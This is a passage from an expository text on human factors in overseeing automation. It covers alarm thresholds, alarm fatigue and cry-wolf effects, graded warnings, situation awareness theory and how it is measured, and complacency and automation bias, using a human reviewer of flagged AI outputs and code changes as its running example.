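A designer who considered only the flag, and counted a miss as about 250 times as harmful as a false alarm, would choose the 95 per cent setting. That setting marks the most bad outputs, but the reviewer finds the fewest with it. If a second reviewer joined him and they could make 192 checks between them, the 95 per cent setting would be the best of the four. The right threshold therefore depends on staffing as well as on the flag.

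Low predictive values are normal in practice. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) gives figures for the conflict probe, software that warns American air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close. Engineers tested it on recorded Chicago traffic, with the flights shifted in time to create conflicts. It detected 94 per cent of the conflicts and gave false alarms on 13 per cent of the other encounters, but only 12 per cent of its alerts were valid. On Washington traffic, better settings cut the false alerts for each valid one from about nine to about four.

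### Compliance and reliance

In 2001, the psychologist Joachim Meyer named two ways of responding to an imperfect alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is taking no action when it is silent. A perfectly rational operator's compliance would depend on the alarm's positive predictive value, and her reliance on its negative predictive value. False alarms would make her slower to act when the alarm sounded, but no more anxious when it was silent. Misses would make her watch the raw readings while the alarm was silent, but would not make her doubt it when it sounded.

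In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people behave like this. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while also watching a gauge, which took some mental arithmetic to read, and pressing a key when it left its safe range. This failure occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had an alarm that was always right. The other two had alarms that were right 60 per cent of the time. One sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

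| Aid | Sensitivity to gauge failures (d′) | Response time, all failures | Response time when a true alarm sounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect alarm | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Alarm with misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |
| Alarm with false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |

Misses had the effect Meyer's distinction implies. Students whose alarm often missed failures acted on every true alarm, and did so as fast as students with a perfect alarm. But they did worse on the joystick task because they had to keep looking at the gauge.

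False alarms worsened both the students' response to alarms and their steering while the alarm was silent. Students took about four times as long to act on a true alarm, which suggests that they were checking the gauge first, and they still agreed with 35 per cent of the false ones. Their steering suffered even though this alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded. Their average steering error was higher than that of the group whose alarm missed some failures (243 against 182), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

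Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons. Frequent alarms interrupt people. A false alarm is also more noticeable than a miss, so it may lower trust in the whole system, including when it is silent. And people who expect to have to verify an alarm may look at the gauge in advance. The design of the experiment may have added to the effect. The alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so silences seldom lasted more than a few seconds. Half the trials contained a failure, and only 56 per cent of the alarms were true, so the alarm gave the students almost no information.

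Other experiments found the same asymmetry with less extreme alarms. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of people flying a simulated drone and found that frequent false alarms drew their gaze towards the raw readings and away from their other tasks. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) found that compliance did not depend on the negative predictive value, but reliance did depend on the positive predictive value. Meyer's two responses are therefore separate, but false alarms weaken both. For a reviewer, this would mean that a flag with many false alarms wastes his time on the outputs it marks and also leads him to search the unmarked outputs, where he will find almost nothing.

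### Cry-wolf effects and alarm fatigue

People who hear many false alarms respond to later alarms slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reviews two experiments from 1995 that measured it. Getty and colleagues found that people responded quickly when 39 per cent or more of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25 per cent were. Bliss and colleagues found that most participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, a habit called probability matching. About a tenth of participants responded to all alarms or to none.

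Probability matching does badly when a person has only the alarm to go on, though it feels like a sensible compromise. Suppose 30 of 100 alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the other 70. A person who ignores every alarm is right 70 times, while one who responds to a random 30 is right about 58 times, because only about 9 of those 30 are true and the other 21 are false.

The relative harm of misses and false alarms can reverse this, as it can for the reviewer's own threshold. His flag marks 9 outputs correctly and 99 wrongly, so treating every flagged output as bad does less harm than passing them all if a miss is more than 11 times as harmful as a false alarm. It can therefore make sense to respond every time to an alarm that is nearly always wrong, such as a smoke detector.

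Manzey and colleagues ran their own test in a simulated chemical plant, where 56 students did sums to order supplies while an alarm marked containers of faulty product. The alarm had the same hit rate (80 per cent) and false alarm rate (40 per cent) for everyone. Only the share of faulty containers differed between groups, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10 to 90 per cent across the groups. The students could not check the containers, and the experimenters deducted the same number of points for a miss as for a false alarm.

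By the second half of the session, students responded to about 16 per cent of alarms when a tenth of them were true, and to nearly all when 70 per cent or more were. Individual students differed widely. Of the 35 for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, 16 responded to some, and 3 responded to practically all. An organisation that knows only the average response to its alarms would not know that some of its staff ignore nearly all of them. The experiment also shows that staff can respond to an alarm in one plant and ignore the same alarm in another, simply because the second plant has fewer faults.

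In three further experiments, which brought the total to 256 participants, people could check the alarm against other data, and they ignored far fewer alarms. This held however much effort a check required, but it depended on how much other work the participants had. A reviewer can always open the output and read it, so he is less likely to ignore flags outright than someone with no access to the evidence. He may still run out of time, or his checks may become cursory.

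Hospital staff call the problem alarm fatigue. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89 per cent of them false, so the alarms' predictive value was close to that of the conflict probe and the reviewer's flag.

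Warnings in prescribing software have a similar record. Nanji and colleagues (2018), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied three years of alerts at one teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 73 per cent of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs, but the researchers judged about 60 per cent of the overrides they assessed to be appropriate. A high override rate may therefore mean that the alerts are poor, that the staff are careless, or both, and only a review of individual cases can show which.

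### When an aid is worse than none

An aid that is wrong often enough should do more harm than good. Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find that point in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*. As Rein and colleagues describe the method, Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one, and scored each by whether the aid made performance significantly better, significantly worse or neither. They fitted a line relating these scores to the aid's reliability, the share of all its judgments that were right. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70 per cent reliability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

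Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, explain that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75 per cent, even where they would do better ignoring it. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*, point out that operators also often rely too little on an alarm, so that together they detect less well than the alarm would alone. They consider overconfidence and lack of trust as possible causes.

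The figure of 70 per cent is much less certain than its wide use suggests. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using stricter rules for including comparisons and the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their crossover was similar, at 65 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent. Only two of their 12 studies contained any comparison in which the aid did harm. The same research group had run both, with similar tasks, and one was the joystick experiment. Without them, there would have been no crossover to estimate. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms*, a 2024 paper on air traffic control, still cites 67 per cent as the level associated with gains.

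Like any score based on the share of correct answers, reliability can also mislead when bad cases are rare. The reviewer's flag scores 90 per cent, but a flag that never marked anything would score 99. The score also depends on which uneventful cases are counted. In the Chicago test, the conflict probe scored 88 per cent when the engineers counted every harmless encounter it ignored as a correct answer, and 12 per cent when they counted none. The 70 per cent rule is therefore unsuitable for approving or rejecting a flag for rare faults. Rein and colleagues looked for a similar cut-off based on positive predictive value, but found no reliable relationship between that value and how much an aid helped.

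### Graded warnings

A yes-or-no alarm marks an output that barely crosses the threshold the same way as one that is almost certainly bad, although the software usually has the information to distinguish them. A likelihood alarm adds one or more further thresholds so that, for example, an amber "warning" means a fault is possible and a red "alarm" means it is likely.

A designer could divide the reviewer's 108 flagged outputs into red and amber groups by adding a second threshold that half of the bad outputs exceed. The red group would contain 5 bad outputs and about 5 good ones. The amber group would contain about 98 outputs, including the other 4 bad ones. If the reviewer checked the red group first, he would find half of the day's bad outputs in 50 minutes. If he spent the rest of the day on the amber group, he would find about 8.5 in all, compared with 8 when he took flagged outputs at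 random. The gain comes entirely from the order in which he checks the outputs, since the flag is no more sensitive than before.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) introduced the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Their participants steered a target while deciding from a set of four numbers whether a signal was present, and a simulated monitoring system showed how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that graded displays can help people divide their attention between tasks and need not add to the load on it. The experiment provides only limited evidence, because it had four participants and the graded display had an advantage over a two-state alarm only when the workload was high.

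*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared an ordinary alarm with a graded one. Sixty people worked in the same simulated plant, half with each system. Both systems marked 68 containers, which the graded system divided into 52 warnings and 16 alarms. Fourteen of those alarms were true. Half of each group could open a picture of a container to check whether it was faulty.

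| Response | Ordinary alarm | Graded: alarm | Graded: warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check possible: repaired the container | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Check possible: repaired without checking | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Check possible: checked first | 92% | 37% | 92% |

Among people who could not check, those with the graded system made fewer wrong decisions, but people who could check made about equally few errors with either system. Whether or not they could check, people with the graded system completed more of their other work. This last result is more relevant to reviewers, because people who can look at the evidence will make good decisions with a crude flag if they have the time, and grading mainly saves them some of that time.

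Grading also has drawbacks. Participants who could not check still ignored more than two-thirds of the warnings, some of which were true, so the cry-wolf effect had moved to the amber group. In the reviewer's amber group, only 4 per cent of outputs are bad, half the share in the undivided set, so he would have some justification for never opening it. Participants who could check accepted most red alarms without checking, although one in eight was false.

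The evidence on adding more levels is mixed. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, found that people made the fewest errors with four states (three kinds of alert plus silence), more with three, and the most with an ordinary two-state alarm. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from the extra level in a cockpit traffic display, although their levels showed how close another aircraft would come rather than how likely the warning was to be true.

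The Berlin group later added a comparison missing from earlier work, a two-state alarm with a strict threshold. None of the 59 participants whose data they analysed could check the containers. Most people with the four-state system ignored the lowest level of warning, and about half treated the next level up as a full alarm. In effect, they reduced the four states to two. The strict two-state alarm did best. Its settings imply that it missed about a quarter of the faulty containers, but the people using it let the fewest through because they acted on every alarm. People using the more sensitive alarm ignored so many alerts that they let through more additional faulty containers than the extra sensitivity had caught.

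Sorkin and Woods had predicted this kind of result, but it would not hold everywhere. Thirty per cent of the containers were faulty, and participants were penalised no more for a miss than for a false alarm, conditions that already favour a strict threshold. Where a miss is disastrous, or where people can check the alarms, a designer has more reason to accept false alarms and use graded warnings. AI risk scores, such as those that sort medical images for radiologists, go further by ranking every case in the queue.

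### Setting a threshold

Anyone who sets a threshold has to know the base rate, which will change. Suppose the company improves its AI system until only one output in 1,000 is bad. The same flag would then mark about 101 outputs a day, nearly as many as before, but fewer than 1 per cent of them would be bad. On most days the reviewer would find at most one fault, and on some days none. The evidence from the Berlin plant and the prevalence experiments suggests that he would respond to fewer flags and look less carefully at the outputs he opened. The company therefore has to reset the threshold when the system improves, or the reviewer will lose trust in the flag just when each remaining fault has become harder to find.

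The extra checking that a more sensitive flag requires is easier to weigh one step at a time than as an overall average, which can hide how much work each step adds. At the 90 per cent setting, the reviewer would need nine hours to check every flagged output, or an average of one hour for each bad output he finds. Moving from 90 to 95 per cent adds 79 flagged outputs but only half a bad one, so each additional bad output would take about 13 hours of checking. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. The designer of an AI agent faces the same calculation when deciding which of its actions to hold for a person's approval.

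How independent the person's check is of the flag also matters. The table of thresholds assumed that a full check always gives the right answer. In Sorkin and Woods's model, a second detector adds less the more closely its evidence matches the first one's. A flag that reacts to edits in the permission code won't go off when someone puts a cache in front of that code, and a reviewer who reads only the flagged lines will miss the fault for the same reason. If he runs the page as two different customers, he has evidence the flag didn't use and can find a leak whether or not the flag went off.

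## Situation awareness as a theory and a measurement, from 1988

An alarm can direct an operator to the right reading, but she may still not understand what it means, as happened at Three Mile Island. The operators there lacked what fighter pilots already called situation awareness. Histories of the subject usually begin with Oswald Boelcke, a German ace of the First World War, who taught that a pilot must become aware of the enemy before the enemy becomes aware of him. By the 1980s American military pilots were using the term, and aircraft makers wanted to know whether a new cockpit display would increase or reduce pilots' situation awareness.

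Mica Endsley worked for the aircraft maker Northrop when she published her three-level definition in 1988. Other people used the phrase more loosely. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* quotes a complaint by Nadine Sarter and David Woods that a commonly accepted definition was "still missing". Even without an agreed definition, researchers attributed accidents to a lack of situation awareness. The same work describes a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps in which Hartel, Smith and Prince found this to be the leading cause.

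### From cues to a forecast

Endsley (1995) explained in *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems* how a person reaches the three levels. The process usually starts with a goal. Suppose the plant operator wants to keep the storage tank from running dry or overflowing. This goal brings to mind a mental model, which is her long-term knowledge of how such a tank works. The pump fills the tank, the outlet valve empties it, and the level depends on the difference between the two flows. From this model, she knows which readings matter, so she looks at the pump, the valve and the level.

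The readings enter her working memory, which holds only a few items and loses them within seconds unless she keeps them in mind. She understands them faster if they match a pattern she has learned through long practice. For example, "pump running, valve shut, level rising" may match the pattern for failed level control. A trainee who hasn't learned that pattern has to hold all three readings in mind while he works out how they fit together, and he may forget one. The operator then runs her mental model forward to estimate when the tank will overflow. All this takes time, and people who have only been watching automation tend to start with poorer awareness of the situation.

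She also uses the model to fill gaps. If she has not looked at the valve, she will assume it is open, its usual position. Such default values save effort and are usually right, but they also let her form a complete and confident picture that includes things she never perceived.

So far her goal has determined where she looks, which psychologists call top-down or goal-driven processing. In data-driven processing, a cue she was not looking for redirects her attention. If a gas detector sounds beside the tank, her goal changes from controlling the level to stopping a leak. She then uses a different mental model and looks at different instruments. Endsley argued that people have to alternate between the two. An operator would miss the leak if she only pursued her goal, and would respond to every flashing light if she only reacted to cues.

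Data-driven processing helps the reviewer of the invoice change less than it helps a control room operator, so his initial goal probably matters more. If he sets out to confirm that the page is faster, he will look at the cache and the timing results and may never think about privacy.

Endsley separated awareness from what people do with it. An operator may know that the tank is about to overflow and still press the wrong button. A reviewer who has misunderstood a change may reject it for untidy formatting and happen to prevent a leak. The theory therefore predicts only that better awareness makes good performance more likely, so a few exceptions cannot refute it.

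### Where awareness fails

Endsley also classified awareness errors by level and cause. The table gives her categories as listed in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016), with invented examples from the invoice change.

| Level | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Information not available | The reviewer has no access to the permission code |
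| Perception | Hard to detect | The cache lookup is one line among 400 |
| Perception | Not looked at | He never opens the tests |
| Perception | Misperceived | He misreads which of two steps comes first |
| Perception | Forgotten | He notices the order of the steps, answers a message and forgets it |
| Comprehension | Missing or incomplete mental model | He does not know how a shared cache works |
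| Comprehension | Wrong mental model | He thinks each customer has a separate cache |
| Comprehension | Over-reliance on default values | He assumes that this page checks permission first because the others do |
| Projection | Missing or incomplete mental model | He sees that some requests skip the check but cannot foresee who will make them |
| Projection | Over-projection of current trends | Nothing leaked in a trial with ten customers, so he expects no leaks with 10,000 |

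Jones and Endsley (1996) applied this scheme to incidents reported to NASA's confidential aviation safety system. They placed 76 per cent of the awareness errors at perception, 20 per cent at comprehension and 3 per cent at projection. The most common single error, about a third of the total, was failing to look at information that was available. If these figures are right, they support improving displays and alarms, because most of the errors occurred before the pilots had anything to interpret.

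Schulz and colleagues found a different balance of errors in hospitals. Two experts read 200 consecutive cases from a German reporting system for anaesthesia and critical care, and identified an awareness error in 163. Perception accounted for 47 per cent of these errors, comprehension for 39 per cent and projection for 15 per cent. An article in Hospital Healthcare Europe describes a similar analysis of 100 Spanish incidents, which found awareness errors in 65 per cent.

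The split between levels depends partly on a coding rule. When one error led to another, Schulz and colleagues counted only the more basic one. They recorded only a perception error, for example, if nobody attached an oxygen sensor and a doctor then failed to realise that the patient's oxygen was falling. The rule makes comprehension errors look rarer than they are. The experts also found the levels hard to tell apart, and at first agreed on the level in only 67 per cent of cases.

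One of the reports shows how hard it can be to tell a comprehension error from a perception error. A nurse told an anaesthetist that a syringe of painkiller was ready, and the anaesthetist connected it. The patient's heart rate and blood pressure rose, and deepening the anaesthesia did not help. The nurse then came back and asked whether the anaesthetist had added the drug, because the syringe contained only saline. Schulz and colleagues classified this as over-reliance on a default value, which is a comprehension error. But they acknowledge that the anaesthetist may not have perceived the drug's ampoule, which was lying next to the syringe.

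### Asking people what they know

These analysts inferred awareness from reports of what had gone wrong. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley also introduced in 1988, measures it more directly. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participants cannot predict, blanks the displays, asks them about the situation and compares their answers with the simulation's true state.

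Smith, Endsley (Tristan, not Mica) and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used freezes of this kind with 31 people in a simulated cockpit. They divided a 24-minute session into 12 trials of varying length and after each asked 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level, from a bank of 91. To test perception, they might ask whether a certain fuel pump was on. For comprehension, they might ask whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling, which depends on several pumps, and for projection, whether the tank would pass its lower limit in the next 30 seconds.

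An organisation could test its reviewer in the same way, by closing the invoice change partway through his review and asking six questions.

| Level | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Does the new code check permission before it looks in the cache? | No |
| Perception | Does each test use only one customer? | Yes |
| Comprehension | Does every request for an invoice still go through the permission check? | No |
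| Comprehension | Is an invoice that is not yet in the cache still protected? | Yes |
| Projection | Would the existing tests detect a leak between customers? | No |
| Projection | After release, could one customer open another's invoice? | Yes |

A reviewer who gets the perception questions right and the comprehension questions wrong has read the code but doesn't understand how its parts interact, so he may need training in how caches work. If he gets only the fifth question wrong, he understands the code but would trust a successful test run too much. Half the answers are "yes", so answering "yes" to everything scores no better on average than guessing.

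Six questions are too few to judge anyone, because a person who guessed would get at least five right about one time in nine. Over ten changes, or 60 questions, guessing would produce 40 or more right answers less than 1% of the time. The questions also give hints. After reading the last one, the reviewer will look for a leak, so his decision on that change no longer shows how he would have done unaided. Somebody also has to know the right answers in advance, so questions about a hidden fault require a planted or previously diagnosed case.

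The freeze is also artificial because the reviewer has to rely on memory while the screen is blank, but in ordinary work he can look at the code again. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed in studies of air traffic control, avoids this by keeping the displays visible while the work continues. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when ready, and the experimenter records both the answer and the time it took. Durso reasoned that knowing where to find a fact is also a form of awareness. A reviewer who says within three seconds that uncached invoices are still protected either knew this or knew exactly where to look, while one who needs 40 seconds is probably working it out for the first time.

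With SPAM, people can put off a question until they are less busy, so the method may miss the moments when their awareness is worst. A slow answer may also reflect a heavy workload as well as poor awareness.

### Self-ratings and body signals

A cheaper method is to ask people to rate themselves. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which dates from 1990, a person completes ten seven-point scales after a task. Some concern the demands of the situation (D), some the attention the person could supply (S) and some the person's understanding (U). The total is

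SART = U − (D − S).

Suppose the reviewer's ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 18 for supply and 8 for demand. His score is 15 − (8 − 18) = 25. The next day's changes are more complicated, and he rates demand at 14. His score falls to 19, although he rates his understanding the same.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, cite evidence of this problem. In ratings from licensed control-room operators, demand and supply varied with mental workload, but understanding did not. Wang and colleagues therefore analysed the three parts separately. They used SART with 18 people monitoring simulated self-driving cars and drones, in trials too short to interrupt. Participants had higher overall scores when a vibrating vest indicated the position of hazards than when they had only the screens, even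 if the screens were off while they used the vest. Self-ratings cannot show whether participants knew more or felt more confident with a simpler signal.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that most studies found no significant correlation between SART self-ratings and question-based scores. Endsley argues that this is because self-ratings reflect confidence and workload. If so, they would be most misleading for the reviewers who most need help, those who are confident in a wrong mental model.

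Physiological measures do not require questions or ratings. Smith and colleagues recorded brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin response in their simulated cockpit, and built statistical models to predict people's answers from these signals. They scored the models with Q², where 1 means perfect prediction of new data and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The models scored 0.36 for total awareness, 0.26 for projection and 0.14 for perception, but 0.00 for comprehension, so they could not usefully predict whether people understood what they saw. Similarly, an eye tracker could show that the reviewer had looked at the permission code, but not that he had understood its relation to the cache.

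### SAGAT and SPAM compared

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared the two question methods, SAGAT and SPAM, by the share of studies in which each detected a difference in awareness that the researchers had expected, such as one between experts and novices. She called this share sensitivity, but it is unrelated to d′. SAGAT scored 94 per cent and SPAM 64 per cent. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, the SAGAT figure comes from 64 studies that used the method as intended, and the score across all 152 studies was 85.5 per cent.

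Endsley also found that SPAM worsened performance or raised workload in six of the 15 studies that checked for this. SAGAT did neither in any of 11 studies, although its freezes look disruptive. She found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, which weakens the objection that blanking the screen makes SAGAT a memory test.

These results favour SAGAT, but Endsley invented it, and her scoring assumes that every expected difference was real. If a new display had no effect on awareness, a method that correctly showed no difference would score lower. *Measuring Situation Awareness* still recommends SAGAT as current best practice, although it found mixed evidence of reliability (consistency) for question methods in general.

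### How well awareness predicts performance

The theory implies that people with higher awareness scores should usually perform better. Endsley's meta-analysis gave average correlations with performance of about 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues showed in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020) that she had averaged only the results that were statistically significant or nearly so. When they included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the same papers, the overall average fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

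Endsley had also given a paper full marks for predictiveness if it contained at least one significant correlation. Bakdash and colleagues calculated how easy that is. With a true correlation of 0.29 and 24 participants, the median in these papers, a single test has a 41 per cent chance of reaching significance. The median paper reported three correlations, so its chance of at least one success was

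1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79 per cent.

Endsley's reason for filtering was that not all awareness is relevant to all performance. This is fair, since knowing the pressure in one tank will not help an operator control another. But she used statistical significance to decide what was relevant, so results that went against the theory could not count. Researchers can avoid this by specifying in advance which questions are relevant to which decisions.

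Bakdash (2021) and a partly different team then searched the literature systematically and combined 678 results from 77 papers. The average correlation was 0.26, with a plausible range for individual results from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association. If both scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.26 means that a reviewer with above-average awareness has about a 58 per cent chance of above-average performance, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. This supports the theory's general claim, but an organisation that chose its overseers by awareness scores alone would often choose the wrong ones.

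### Circular explanations and folk models

Some critics think the concept itself is the problem. In 1995 the psychologist John Flach warned that it invites circular explanation. An investigator may infer from an operator's wrong response that she had lost situation awareness, then cite that loss as the cause of the response. Flach accepted the term as a label for a problem worth studying, but objected to treating it as a cause.

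One example of this reasoning is an Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation article, *Three quarters of preventable patient harm stems from situation awareness breakdowns*, which states that at least three quarters of errors in medicine "are human errors, or ultimately situation awareness errors". If the two terms mean the same thing, situation awareness errors cannot explain human errors. Flach's objection also applies to incident studies like those of the pilots and anaesthetists, because the analysts knew that something had gone wrong before they looked for an awareness error. Such studies also do not show how often people with equally incomplete awareness of the situation had no incident.

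Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel extended the criticism in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They argued that situation awareness, like complacency, is a folk model, a common-sense idea presented as science. In their account, folk models replace one broad label with another instead of breaking the problem into parts, as a scientific explanation would. They also argued that no evidence can refute these models and that people apply them far beyond the situations they were meant for.

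There are two ways to explain how the invoice leak got through. One is that the reviewer lost situation awareness. The other is that the permission code was in a file he had to open separately, every test used a single customer, and he had a few minutes to review the change. Someone can check each part of the second explanation and act on it, while the first leaves nothing to fix except the reviewer. The first also depends on hindsight, since the investigator knows which line mattered and the reviewer did not. If Dekker and Hollnagel are right, organisations should refuse "loss of awareness" as a finding in any incident report, and should not expect much from telling overseers to be more aware.

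Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness is a viable scientific construct supported by a large body of experiments. They argued mainly that researchers can measure it separately from performance, with questions, ratings and physiological signals, which avoids the circularity Flach described. An experimenter who freezes a simulation before anything has gone wrong gets a score that does not depend on the outcome. The experimenter can then test whether people with low scores handle the next fault worse, and the result could refute the claim that situation awareness predicts performance.

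The reply works for experiments, but it does not help an investigator who has only the accident as evidence. It also makes the concept's value depend on its predictive power, which has been modest so far. When researchers keep only the significant correlations, their selection of results makes the reasoning circular again.

If Parasuraman and colleagues are right, an organisation can use awareness questions to find a confusing display or an ill-prepared reviewer before a fault occurs. This would be useful when only 10 of 1,000 outputs are bad, because the organisation can question a reviewer about any output but can measure his hit rate only on the bad ones. Awareness is only weakly linked to performance on average, however, so the organisation would still need to plant faults to find out whether he catches them.

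### Awareness spread across people and tools

Neville Stanton and colleagues made a different criticism in 2006. Their theory of distributed situation awareness holds that researchers should study the whole system of people and tools, because no one person in a control room or on a ship has the complete picture. Each person has the part needed for a particular job, and these parts must be compatible but need not be identical. Awareness depends on information reaching the right place at the right time. Researchers therefore map which information is in use and who or what passes it on, instead of testing one person's knowledge.

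For the invoice change, this approach would focus less on what the reviewer knew. The billing team knew that invoices were private, the permission code contained the rule, and the server's logs would have recorded one customer opening another's invoice. The failure was that none of this information reached the reviewer or the tests. The best remedy might be an automatic test with two customers, which would stop the leak even if the reviewer never thought about privacy. Asking only the reviewer SAGAT questions would not have pointed to this remedy.

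Endsley replied to her critics in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015). She rejected the common reading of her three levels as a fixed sequence, since people often start from an understanding or an expectation and use it to decide what to look for. She also denied that her model was purely data-driven or relied entirely on working memory, and the 1995 theory supports her on both points. She argued against Stanton's group that tools and displays hold information but are not aware of anything. In her view, teams can share awareness only through what their members individually know.

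Much of this last dispute is about what to call awareness, but the two sides would organise oversight differently. Stanton's view implies that an organisation should follow information through the whole process and could reasonably leave a reviewer ignorant of anything a reliable test covers. Endsley's view implies that it should make sure some particular person can combine the information, because an unread log will not lead anyone to intervene. The two-customer test works well against a leak that somebody has already imagined, but the organisation still depends on a person who understands enough of the system to notice a fault that nobody has imagined.

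## Complacency and automation bias, from 1993

A person can notice an unforeseen fault only if they are looking when it occurs. By the 1970s, aviation investigators suspected that dependable automation made pilots stop looking. NASA's incident reporting system categorised this as complacency, which its coding manual defined as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". That definition mixes an attitude with a behaviour, and incident reports alone could not show that automation caused either.

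### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence. They tested 40 people in two experiments using a simple flight simulation. In the first, which Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, 24 people worked on three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, and switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. The third task, watching four temperature and pressure meters, was automated.

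Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, a malfunction shifted a meter's pointer away from its normal position. Usually the software detected the shift, lit a red warning and corrected it within four seconds. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the meter reset itself. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks, but warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

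The software's reliability was constant for half of the participants. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5 per cent) for six of them and 9 (56.25 per cent) for the other six. For the remaining 12 participants, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed 12 blocks.

The two groups had been equally good at spotting malfunctions by hand, and they did not differ clearly in the first automated block. After the fourth block, people with variable automation caught more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions that the software missed, while people with constant automation caught about a third on average. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the variable group.

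More practice does not explain why the variable group did better. That group had an average of 4.5 malfunctions to catch in each block, while the constant low-reliability group had seven and still did badly. Parasuraman and colleagues drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which a person forms a fixed view of a device when first encountering it and never revises that view if the device behaves the same way each time.

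More surprisingly, people were no better at monitoring software that missed seven malfunctions in every block than software that missed two. With six people at each level, though, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Even the better software failed twice in ten minutes, far more often than most automation that people supervise at work. The researchers suspected that complacency would also limit performance with automation that was 99 per cent reliable, but did not test this.

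### Why the effect depended on other tasks

In the second experiment, participants had only the meters to monitor, and they detected failures very efficiently whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. They could evidently see the pointers shift, and watching for half an hour did not in itself make them miss this. Mackworth's watchers also had a single task, and their detection did decline, but his pointer's skips lasted one second, while these malfunctions lasted ten.

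The likely explanation is that the tasks compete for attention. A participant who looks away from the joystick task sees the error at once because the target drifts, but looking away from the meters usually has no consequence, and even a missed malfunction disappears after ten seconds without a visible penalty. She therefore learns to direct her attention to the manual tasks. A participant who monitors only the meters has no other task competing for her attention.

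The variable group did no worse than the constant group on the joystick and fuel tasks, so its extra attention to the meters apparently did not hurt its performance on them. If so, the constant group could have paid the meters the same attention without doing worse on the other tasks, and lack of time cannot explain why it did not. But in a companion experiment with the same tasks, fuel scores varied so much from person to person that a moderate drop in performance would have been hard to detect.

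A code reviewer who fits reviews around his own programming is in the same position as the participants with three tasks. His unfinished program is on his screen and his colleagues ask about it, but nothing reminds him of the lines he skipped in a change he approved.

### Errors of omission and commission

The software in these experiments acted on its own. A decision aid leaves the action to a person, who can make two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to respond to a problem because the aid did not report it. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. If an automated checker examines the invoice change, the reviewer makes an omission error when it reports nothing and he never looks for the leak. He makes a commission error when it recommends removing a sound permission check and he removes it, even though the tests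 in front of him show that the check works.

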